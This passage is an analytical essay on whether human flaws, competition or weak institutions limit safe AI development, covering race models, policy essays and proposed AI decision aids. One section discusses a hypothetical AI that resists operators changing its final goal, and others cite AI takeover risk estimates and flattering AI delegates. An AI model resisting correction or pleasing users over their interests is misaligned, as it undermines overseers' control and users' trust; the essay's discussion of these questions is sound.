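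These are reasons to expect AI assistance to be insufficient, but they do not show that it would be useless, and Dai does not claim that. In 2018 he called AI a possible "huge opportunity" to address human safety problems. When someone later asked what AI systems should work on if nobody could arrange a pause, he answered that good strategic advice would help a lot. His case for holding AI back therefore depends on whether the help would arrive, and people would accept it, before anyone used the same technology to do something irreversible.

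The next section takes up large-scale coordination, which Dai left off this list.

### Builders, overseers and alignment targets

Dai's argument that people are not yet fit to be builders, overseers or alignment targets (the people whose values an AI should follow) has roughly four steps:

1. People judge well only in fairly familiar conditions, and others can easily mislead them outside those conditions.
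2. Powerful AI will create unfamiliar conditions and stronger means of persuasion.
3. Building AI, overseeing it and choosing its values all depend on human judgement, and some mistakes will be impossible to undo.
4. Nothing that people can have ready in time will make up for the weakness of their judgement.

The first step is true of many people, but perhaps not equally of everyone. Althaus is most worried about malevolent traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and about fanatical ideologies (*David Althaus's Shortform*). If most of the danger comes from a small number of cruel or fanatical people, humanity could become much safer by keeping them away from power, without repairing everyone else. That would be hard but far quicker than a Long Self-Correction. Dai's examples are meant to show that decent and intelligent people are dangerous too, because they can do great harm while sincerely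 trying to help.

The second step depends on speed. People have adapted their morals to large changes before, such as the growth of cities and the spread of contraception, but they had generations to do it. They might adapt again if powerful AI arrived over three centuries, so this step is much more plausible if the change takes ten years.

The third step needs to consider the three roles separately. Flawed people can build safe things if they can learn from failure. Aircraft designers are no wiser than other people, but investigators study each crash and the designers change the next model. So the builders of AI need great wisdom only where a first failure could leave no chance to learn from it. That may still be too much to ask, but it is a narrower problem than being generally unfit to build AI.

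Overseers face a harder task, since they have to judge a system that may be better at arguing than they are. Using several overseers helps much more if they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three overseers has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it only once in a thousand times. If they share a weakness that makes them accept it, the chance could be close to 10 per cent, and adding thirty more overseers would barely help. The flaws Dai describes are worrying because most of them are widely shared. Overseers from very different traditions would give better protection than a larger group of similar people.

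Work in academic philosophy supports the claim about alignment targets. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that we have reason to distrust some human values because of how natural selection shaped them. For example, evolution would have favoured people who cared more about relatives than strangers, whether or not relatives matter more. They say that, under a wide range of moral theories, solving the alignment problem requires careful attention to such arguments. They add that it is not obvious what AI should be aligned with instead.

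Dai suggested in 2018 that an AI could take its final goals from idealised humans, such as simulated copies of real people who live in a safe and supportive virtual world and have new experiences only when they are ready for them. Running such a simulation would take far too much computing power, so in the meantime the AI would learn from actual people and treat what they said as a hint about those goals. If those people became corrupt, the AI could later stop relying on them.

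But to work as intended, this AI would have to resist if its real operators tried to change its final goal, whereas many safety researchers want an AI that lets people correct it. An AI that accepts correction will also accept it from a corrupt operator. One that refuses can protect people from their own corruption, but they could not fix it if its idea of an idealised human were wrong. Dai's argument gives a reason to distrust obedience, but it does not show that disobedience would be safer. Someone who thinks designers often make mistakes should probably prefer an AI that people can still correct.

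The last step is the least certain, because it predicts how quickly help will arrive. It also applies to Dai's own proposal, since the people who carried out the Long Self-Correction would start with all eight flaws and would have to decide what to repair, whom to trust and when to stop. Dai's argument therefore depends on the claim that flawed people do less harm when they correct themselves slowly than when they build powerful AI quickly. This seems likely, because slow mistakes are usually easier to reverse, but it is a weaker claim than that people are unfit for the job.

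### Does morality have an answer to find?

In the 2026 discussion, one critic rejected the idea that humanity lacks a moral framework the way it might lack a cure for a disease. The critic argued that tribes with rules such as "don't kill members of your own tribe" survived while others died out, and that morality is our name for those rules. Philosophers later tried to summarise the rules in general theories. On the critic's view, these theories fit badly because they compress a messy history, so their failure does not show that people have missed a hidden truth.

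Even if this account is right, it gives no method for extending the old rules to new cases, and the critic admitted that some questions stay open. Another reader argued that people have no "true values" to discover in unfamiliar situations and have to construct values as they go. Someone else replied that there may be several legitimate ways to do this and also some illegitimate ones. A good process should reject slavery and avoid cults, though exactly how libertarian the result is may not matter. If many outcomes are acceptable, humanity is more likely to reach one of them, which makes Dai's problem easier, but manipulation or overconfidence could still lead people to a bad one.

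The critic also made the useful demand that Dai replace the general complaint about moral frameworks with a list of the questions humanity must answer before it does anything irreversible. Such a list would be shorter, and people could argue about each item.

Dai wrote something like a sample of it in 2018, in reply to a different objection. A commenter had said that reflection is the dangerous part of human nature and instinct is the safeguard. In the commenter's view, a grand theory may persuade someone to kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but he will feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. History gives this objection a good deal of support, since ideologies have led clever people to defend mass murder.

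Dai answered with a puzzle. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that seemingly conscious creatures have evolved inside it. May you switch it off? Does it matter whether you save the game first, or whether you intend to resume it? What if identical copies are running elsewhere? Instinct offers little help, because nobody's ancestors faced anything similar. Leaving the game on isn't necessarily safe either, since it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

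In the conversation that followed, one commenter borrowed a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is to destroy something unique forever. Switching off a saved game would then be acceptable as long as someone might resume it. Dai replied that this principle values the creatures as stores of knowledge and ignores whether they are happy or suffering. The principle sounded reasonable until he applied it to a creature in endless pain. He later suggested that people should use instinct and reasoning to check each other, though he noted that both can be wrong in the same direction.

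A 2026 reader took the distrust of reflection further, arguing that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they learn things. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might end up with different values from someone who does the reverse. The reader suggested not pursuing any one set of values too hard, and starting with changes that almost everyone can accept, such as ending poverty. This is sensible advice for flawed people because it limits the damage if they are wrong. It helps less with all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to create a superintelligence.

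### Is the desire for status worth keeping?

The same critic who rejected a hidden moral answer also defended status-seeking. He compared it to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it was put there. Societies may give philosophers little status because acting usually does more good than theorising. Status may also be what motivates many people to do anything demanding. Institutions, too, depend on respect that is partly independent of the quality of their work. It is annoying when a politician's mediocre report gets 200 likes and a truer analysis gets five, but no institution would last if people stopped deferring to it whenever it produced mediocre work.

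This is a good argument against trying to abolish the desire for status, but Dai had not proposed that. In a footnote he asked why effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, has no branch devoted to using the desire for status for good ends. He also worried that talking openly about status might strengthen that desire and make people less altruistic. One reader pointed him to the School for Moral Ambition, founded by the writer Rutger Bregman, which runs selective fellowships to make doing good as prestigious as a job in consulting or finance. Dai welcomed the example but said he mainly wanted people to study how status-seeking and altruism affect each other before they tried to use one to encourage the other.

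The two sides therefore agree on more than it first appears. If prestige can attract ambitious graduates to useful work, people can redirect the desire for prestige without centuries of self-improvement. But with powerful AI, that desire would still be dangerous after being redirected, because the enormous prestige of building the first safe superintelligence could lead a developer to believe too early that their design is safe.

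### What FTX shows

Dai cites the collapse of FTX as overwhelming evidence that people overrate their own competence. One critic attributed it instead to ordinary fraud and bad incentives. Another argued that humanity already has a workable morality, since FTX would not have collapsed if its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had followed the usual rules.

Someone may take customers' money out of greed, or because he is sure that his plans for it are so good that the usual rule does not apply to him. Both are fraud, but only the second involves the kind of mistake that worries Dai. The FTX case alone does not show which motive was stronger, so it is poor evidence for a general claim about philosophical competence. It does support the practical lesson that people who want to do a great deal of good should be slow to break ordinary rules.

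MIRI is a clearer example because nobody alleges fraud. But a reader pointed out that to judge its early plan fairly, we have to consider what less careful developers would have done without it. Dai also chose both cases because he thinks they went badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such plans do.

The critic who blamed fraud added that competence varies a great deal, and that some people seem to have settled enough of the philosophy to start building. Even if they have, the rest of us would need a way to recognise them, and confidence is a bad guide because overconfident people have it too. An institution could record people's predictions and give more responsibility to those who were usually right, but this would work better for forecasts about next year than for claims about the good of humanity over a million years.

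### When would humans be safe enough?

One reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Another suggested building a mathematical model of how technology, politics and culture become mismatched, and testing it against historical events. In this reader's view, humanity would be safe once the model showed the system settling into a stable pattern. The first reader said he had suspected the answer would be "never", which would make the proposal to correct human flaws first unworkable.

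A model of that kind seems a long way off, and a stable society could still remain wrong. Judging readiness is difficult on Dai's account because overconfidence is one of the eight flaws he lists. People who had corrected it would be good judges of their own readiness, but those who had not would think they were too.

It may be more practical to ask whether people are ready for a particular step. Aviation authorities test whether a pilot can fly a certain type of aircraft, not whether the pilot is a safe person, and they require a further test for a different type. People could similarly decide whether they understand a specific AI system well enough to use it for a specific purpose, and whether they could withdraw it if they were wrong. This approach fits Ord's plan to assess dangerous technologies one at a time. It works less well for superintelligence, because nobody can take the test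 in advance and there may be no way to withdraw the system.

### Security before correction, or after it?

Ord agreed with much of Dai's diagnosis. This surprised Dai, who had found *The Precipice* much more optimistic and had seen only one of his eight flaws in it, something like the lack of a moral framework. Ord said that his views had changed more in emphasis than in substance, and that he had not explicitly thought about many of the other flaws when he wrote the book. He noticed that Dai's list mostly concerns the ability to gain moral knowledge, while a Long Reflection is supposed to produce the knowledge itself. People need both, so he endorses the two proposals as parts of the same thing. But he was not sure how to turn one of Dai's premises, that "humans are bad at philosophy", into a meaningful statement.

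People are bad at chess compared with the computers that beat them, but nobody has met a better philosopher than the best human ones. Human philosophical ability therefore has to be judged in some other way, such as by how often philosophers agree, how often they later change their minds, or how much a wiser civilisation would have discovered by now. Humanity does look bad on the first two measures, but slow progress and lasting disagreement might also mean that philosophy is hard for any mind.

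Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first and then think. Dai believes humanity can become secure only once the Long Self-Correction is largely finished, because until then its own flaws could send it down a path that leads to the wrong values and is increasingly hard to leave.

Dai and Ord disagree partly because they use the term "security" differently. A permanent moral mistake would deprive humanity of its potential just as a catastrophe would, so on a strict reading Dai is right that a deeply flawed humanity cannot yet be secure, however well it has guarded against war and disease. Ord seems to mean security against the more obvious disasters.

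A hypothetical example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose that humanity reduces the risk of disaster from wars, plagues and machines to 0.1 per cent per century, and then reflects for 50 centuries. Its chance of avoiding all those disasters is about 95 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance per century that its values go permanently wrong, its chance of avoiding both kinds of failure falls to about 58 per cent, and most of the danger comes from its values going wrong during the reflection.

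Ord would question the 1 per cent, since he expects people to notice such traps in time, whereas Dai fears that people inside a trap would see it as progress. They could still agree on much of the early work, such as preventing nuclear war and holding back superintelligence. They would disagree more once the obvious dangers were under control, because Ord would then feel able to take time to think, while Dai would still be looking for ways that thinking could go wrong.

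## The case that competition and weak institutions are the limit

Ord and Dai both ask what people would have to learn, and how they would have to change, before they could safely make irreversible choices. One of Dai's critics thinks the main obstacle is that people cannot act together on what they already know. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he called large-scale coordination "a true precondition" and cited climate change as an example of how bad people are at it. He thought people could deal with their rivalry over status along the way, but would have to solve coordination first.

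Dai's list covers only flaws that even AI might not fix, so he and his critic disagree less than it seems. AI might eventually make coordination easy, but poor coordination could still cause a disaster before then.

In the critic's view, decent and intelligent people can still release dangerous systems. A company may do so only because it expects a rival to release a worse one, and the rival's managers may have equally good intentions and reason the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which all the companies spend less on safety than they would like and their relative positions barely change.

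### Measures that people already know about

The critic cited *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers to take AI risk seriously. The essay tells readers to discount its view because of his role there. It argues that companies and governments already know how to remove much of the risk but don't do it. For example, firms that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, but governments still don't require this. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once expected that making AI safe would take brilliant insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will carry out.

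SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and its highest score was 35 per cent. A company that copied every good practice already used in the industry would score 59 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a great deal without new research, although the remaining 41 points would require practices that no company has yet adopted. One commenter doubted that existing practices would be enough. The essayist agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, but replied that outside testing and incident reports would also show whether the simple measures were failing.

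Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45 per cent if things continue roughly as they are, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7 per cent, which he later raised to 19, if there is a strong international agreement and a slowdown. These estimates are one person's judgements, and they combine the benefits of coordination with those of extra time, so a supporter of the Long Reflection could cite them too.

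According to the same essay, governments fail to act mainly because few policymakers know about the danger. It estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who push for safety even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. Interest can also fade. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* notes that a series of summits that began in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by 2025.

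Some people expect a frightening accident to change this, as plane crashes did for aviation. The writer replies that an accident leads to new rules only if officials already understand what it means and know how to respond. This seems right, but it means the problem is partly a lack of knowledge, which the institutional view was supposed to treat as secondary.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make well-informed people take large risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster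 with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a leading team has a capability of 0.8 and a follower has 0.5. Each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The follower then has about a 70 per cent chance of success, for an expected value of about 0.7, whereas letting the leader win safely is worth only 0.5. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader, expecting this, cuts its own to stay ahead.

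The leader and the follower stop cutting safety when the follower no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must lower its own to *s* − 0.3 to overtake, and overtaking is then worth *s* − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × *s*. These values are equal when *s* is 0.6, so the leader wins with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap stayed at 0.3, enmity of 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the gap shrank to 0.1, the chance would be 80 per cent.

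Both teams know the exact risk and would prefer that both take full precautions, because the leader would then get 1 instead of 0.6 and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. More time to think would not help them, because they have already worked everything out. The shortcoming here is purely institutional, but the model assumes the conditions that produce it, including that there is a single winner and that precautions always slow a team down.

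*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that in the race to human-level AI, a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the risk of one doesn't affect either side's decision, and only the fear that the other will get there first does. The argument holds only if each side expects the other to go ahead just as dangerously, because a side that could reduce the total risk by holding back would still have a reason to do so.

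### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster with two teams. Each team's capability is random, and a wider range means skill matters more and corner-cutting less.

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
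|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, but it knows the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. In these examples, that is enough to keep the team fully safe. If both teams know they are almost level, each can see that a small cut would decide the race. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. Both teams are weak more often in the second row, where knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own.

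This finding suggests that better knowledge won't always make AI development safer. If an AI system gave every company accurate forecasts of its rivals' progress, companies that discovered they were nearly level might become less careful. The finding doesn't cover knowledge of how dangerous AI is, because the model assumes that every team already has it. If real companies underestimate the danger, learning the truth could still make them more careful.

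Later models are more favourable to openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race, so the better-performing state usually wins but not always. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost settles the race. Otherwise it helps more than it harms, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart. They mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

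The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose only once, while real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Cooperation is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because that firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies release new models often, so the second paper is probably the better guide to the next few years, though the last step to superintelligence might be more like a single choice.

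### How much competition matters

Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested firms do not always race. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a shared slowdown. If the danger is high enough, a firm gains by slowing for a while even when its rival never does, so permanent racing is not stable. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader who slowed down alone and later resumed racing earned about 1.5 per cent less than one who never slowed, which was enough to keep a profit-seeking firm racing.

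Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition affects the speed and danger of AI's progress from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In his model, three competing labs make this progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power each used to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Requiring every lab to raise the share it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only to about 54 per cent. He therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which relies on safety controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

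Gan presents these figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, and he sets the strength of competition to match the racing speed he has assumed. His comparison of one lab slowing down with all of them slowing down is more useful. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all labs.

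Experiments can test whether people behave like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a racing game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

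The main predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and those who generally disliked risk chose no more safely than the rest. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had just made one. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, so individual differences mattered as well.

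These findings support the view that competition makes people less careful, though the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. The game also put the risk on the player alone, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. A player who copies an unsafe opponent may be following the incentives or may hate to lose, and the second motive would be closer to Dai's explanation.

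### Payoffs, promises and wants

People could change the outcome of a race by altering the payoffs, making promises checkable or changing what the competitors want. Suppose the same two teams, with enmity at 0.5, both promise to take full precautions. The follower gets 0.5 if it keeps its promise but could get almost 0.7 by breaking it.

A legal penalty worth more than 0.2 would deter cheating, even by a follower who cared only about the payoffs. But the penalty has to be for skipping the precautions, because ordinary liability makes a company pay only after it has caused harm, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no company to pay and no court to order it to.

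Inspectors could check whether the follower keeps its promise. If the leader can see the follower cheating in time to respond, cheating only restarts the race, in which the follower gets 0.3, so the follower has a reason to keep its word even without a fine. It would also do better to drop out of the race and get 0.5, if it could prove that it had stopped. At enmity 1, however, the follower gets nothing whether it keeps the agreement or returns to the race, so inspection alone gives it no reason to cooperate.

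If the teams' goals changed, they might not need laws or inspectors. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could take full precautions and the follower would no longer gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. But a company may fear its rival's success because its investors would lose their money, or because its founder cannot bear to come second. Sharing the profits would help with the first problem, which is about payoffs. The second is the desire for status that Dai describes, which might persist under any contract.

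Laws and inspections therefore have the advantage of working on people as they are, but they are harder to arrange between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a single state. No court could fine the United States or China enough to change its policy, so agreements between them have to rely more on checking compliance and on shared benefits.

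In *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft model of such agreements, the leading country shares some of its technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous work. Under some conditions the deal can hold even when neither side can verify the other's compliance, including some in which simply paying the weaker country would fail. But it depends on the size of the gap between the two countries, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large, so an offer that would work this year might fail once the weaker country had caught up.

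### Who would build the institutions?

One objection is that institutions depend on the people who create and maintain them. If voters do not care about a danger or officials want to avoid trouble, a good law may never pass, or may pass but have no effect. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives this objection a good deal of support. Its writer fears that the European Union's AI law may bring no meaningful penalties, because enforcement also depends on political will. He complains that research brings more prestige than advocacy among people who work on AI policy, and that the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He also describes about ten organisations that worried privately about catastrophic risk but wrote a joint statement that named no specific risk. The people trying to repair the institutions therefore show some of the flaws on Dai's list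 themselves.

The best reply is that institutions depend on good motives less often than individual restraint does. A parent who votes once to close the road outside the village school doesn't have to resist the temptation to drive there each morning. An ambitious inspector can win status by catching a company that cheats. It should also be easier to persuade a thousand policymakers that a danger is real than to make humanity good at philosophy.

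But persuasion is slow too. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, a change barely noticeable in any one person. The writer concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. He also expects AI to speed up research much more than agreement, which casts some doubt on Dai's decision to leave coordination off his list.

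### Do leaders create the race by talking about it?

The models so far start with a race already under way, but leaders may help create a race by telling their followers that one exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common claim that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing endangers the racer too, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

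If this is right, each country might be glad to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and a speech about the need to win could destroy that trust. This fits the middle range in the model of Fudenberg and Koh, where racing and restraint are both stable. Leaders who misjudge their rivals or enjoy a contest would then be partly at fault. But a race that began with a mistake can still be real, because the rival keeps the engineers it has hired and the data centres it has built even if a leader stops believing in the race.

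### Coordinating on the wrong future

Successful coordination could also be dangerous. In the race model, an AI that works counts as a success whatever its owners do with it. A single team with no rivals would take full precautions, so merging all the teams into one project counts as an improvement. But if that project's leaders were cruel or merely overconfident, they could make their mistakes permanent for everyone.

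The policy writer Dean Ball has a more modest worry. He thinks that acting too early could lock in bad rules, and that the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough to make light regulation safer. The political-will essay replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about even, doing nothing is much more dangerous than a bad law. This is persuasive for someone who accepts that estimate, but Ball thinks the risk is far lower. Even if the risk is high, the reply is a better argument for a law that a later parliament can repeal than for a world authority that nobody can remove.

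People with poor values can more safely agree to limit a technology than agree on what to build. Two governments that despise each other's ideals can both sign a limit on training new models, because they only need to fear the same accident. To build a superintelligence together, they would have to agree on far more, including whose values it should follow.

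## The case that AI thinking aids can help people decide better

Two governments that fear the same accident still have to foresee it, agree on terms and check that neither cheats. AI systems well short of superintelligence might help with all three. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that such systems could help humanity avoid catastrophe, and that people worried about it should speed up the development of the useful ones.

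An AI thinking aid helps people reason, forecast, deliberate or negotiate but leaves the decision to them. For example, a doctor might ask a program which diseases could cause a rash, then examine the patient and choose the treatment herself. If the program sent its prescription straight to the pharmacy, that would be a hand-off, which raises other problems.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe tools for understanding what is happening, for reaching agreement, and for particular protective jobs such as spotting new epidemics or doing alignment research. In March 2025 they guessed that around 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools. Forethought has since sketched possible designs for many of these tools, but some designs depend on parts that nobody can yet build well enough.

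### Keeping score of who was right

A commentator whose bold predictions turn out wrong usually faces no consequences and keeps making them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that would make such track records easy to see. It would collect a public figure's past statements, pick out specific claims and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. A reader who came across a chief executive's name in a news story might then see that he is accurate about sales but regularly announces products too early.

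Some claims are too vague to score easily, so Forethought suggests averaging over their plausible meanings. People might protect their scores by saying only obvious things or deleting old mistakes, so the program would track both. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is cheap if thousands of readers share the result.

The tool mainly targets an institutional shortcoming: public debate rewards confidence more than accuracy. Forethought hopes it could help move society towards a state where most public statements are honest because people expect honesty and punish lies.

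Whether a tool that exposes lies would make people more honest depends on how much they mind being caught. Suppose an executive can gain 10 points by exaggerating a safety result and would lose 30 if someone exposed him. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, his expected loss is only 3, so he does better to lie. If the tool raises the chance to 50 per cent, his expected loss is 15 and he does better to tell the truth. But in a society where everyone expects executives to exaggerate, he might lose only 5 if exposed, and he would still gain by lying even if exposure were certain. The tool could therefore protect honesty where people already value it, but it would be less effective at creating honesty elsewhere.

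Forethought thinks the technical problems are smaller than the social ones. Most people may not bother to use such a tool, and those with poor scores will have a strong incentive to call it biased, sue its makers or set up a rival. In response, Forethought mainly proposes publishing the method so that anyone can audit it.

### Second thoughts before a decision

People often regret decisions they made when tired, hurried or angry. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" describes two aids for such moments.

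One is a coach for people thinking through a difficult choice. The program would first agree with the user on what kind of help they want and build a private picture of their habits and concerns. It would then let them do most of the talking, asking occasional questions and challenging what seemed wrong. It might, for example, help someone separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. It would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to expert help.

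The other, a "guardian angel", would run in the background of a person's email, documents and calendar. Suppose a manager is about to approve the release of an AI system at midnight, although a test report in his files describes a serious fault. The program would check for signs that the decision was risky and that he was in a poor state to make it. Depending on how serious the problem looked, it might do nothing, show a small mark, ask a question or give a full warning. It could also offer to hold the message until morning or send the decision to a colleague for a second opinion.

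These aids target competence shortcomings, such as overlooking things, and milder motivational ones. The man at the wedding might take a taxi if his phone offered to book one before he reached his car. But if the manager has thought calmly about the fault and still prefers his bonus, a reminder of his own values won't stop him. Forethought acknowledges that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think that better decisions by people's own standards are good overall.

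It also admits that the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to use one, because they first have to be open to change. Forethought singles out leaders in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everyone else. Their possible reluctance is a serious weakness in the case for such aids. A company could require its managers to use a guardian angel, much as it requires two signatures on a large payment, but the rule would then provide part of the protection.

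### Looking further ahead

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools for strategic awareness, meant to address people's weakness at long-term strategy, a competence shortcoming on Dai's list. One design is a forecasting service that anyone could use as easily as a search engine.

A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The program would turn this into several questions with definite answers, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best models by some date. For each question, it would look up how often similar things have happened, adjust for what is different this time and give a probability. It would then explain the results and how they might differ from what the user wanted to know.

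Forecasting programs can learn from their mistakes, because most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In February 2026, Forethought judged that existing systems were comparable to strong human forecasters, but said that they often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they have learned from. Past frequencies help least with unprecedented events, and some of the most important questions about powerful AI are about such events.

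A related tool would explore what might happen if people took a particular action. The user describes a situation and a possible response, and the program identifies the main people and organisations involved. AI models then play these parts, as people do in a war game, while another model referees by deciding what follows from each move. After hundreds of runs, the program reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments determined the outcome.

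The referee's judgement affects every run, so adding more runs does not correct its biases. Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of keeping to a treaty, but the referee treats it as 70 per cent. Five hundred runs would usually give an answer between 66 and 74 per cent, which looks precise but is too high. Researchers can test the method on past events, but they can't fully check a scenario about 2030 until then. Even so, planners might benefit from seeing a possibility they had not considered.

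Better foresight also helps schemers, and Forethought worries that those who can afford the most computing power will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### Reaching a deal and checking it

Negotiators often fail to reach agreements that both sides would welcome because neither will reveal what it would accept. Reluctance to disclose information also prevents business deals over inventions. *NDAI* (2025) cites research on 1,600 start-ups which found that many partnerships never form because founders fear an investor will copy their idea. Confidentiality agreements give limited protection because the injured party can sue only after the secret is out, and must then prove harm.

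AI could help because a program might use a secret without passing it on. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* sets out how automated negotiation might work:

1. Each side tells its own AI delegate what it wants, and the delegate asks about anything important that remains unclear.
2. The delegates speak in confidence to a neutral AI mediator, which a trusted third party runs.
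3. The mediator looks for deals that every side would like, without telling any side what the others have revealed.
4. Each delegate brings back a proposal and explains what its side would have to give up to get more.
5. The people accept it, reject it or send the delegate back.

Suppose one AI company wants a joint delay of at least two months for safety tests, and its rival could accept up to three. The rival won't admit this, because it expects the first company to demand all three. A mediator given both figures can propose 2.5 months. But each company has a reason to mislead the mediator. If the first claims to need 2.4 months and the second claims it can accept only 2.2, the mediator finds no overlap and the companies get no deal. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove this temptation entirely, and hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

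A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from the British government research agency ARIA, calls negotiation between AI agents "now surprisingly feasible". Forethought is more cautious about high-stakes negotiations, saying that the necessary security does not yet exist and that nobody has solved the problem of AI delegates that please their users instead of serving their interests. It suggests that people start with negotiations over things like the office thermostat.

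A deal also has to last. An AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival had kept to an agreed limit on training, so the rival would not have to show its designs to a competitor. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) calls this confidential monitoring and verification.

In the race between two teams, the follower does better by keeping its promise if the inspector catches cheating more than about half the time. This rough estimate assumes the follower gets 0.5 for keeping its promise, almost 0.7 for cheating undetected, and 0.3 if it is caught and the race restarts. An imperfect inspector could be enough, provided both sides trust it. They might not, since whoever builds it could hide a way for it to steal secrets or overlook violations. The two sides would probably have to build it together or examine every part of it.

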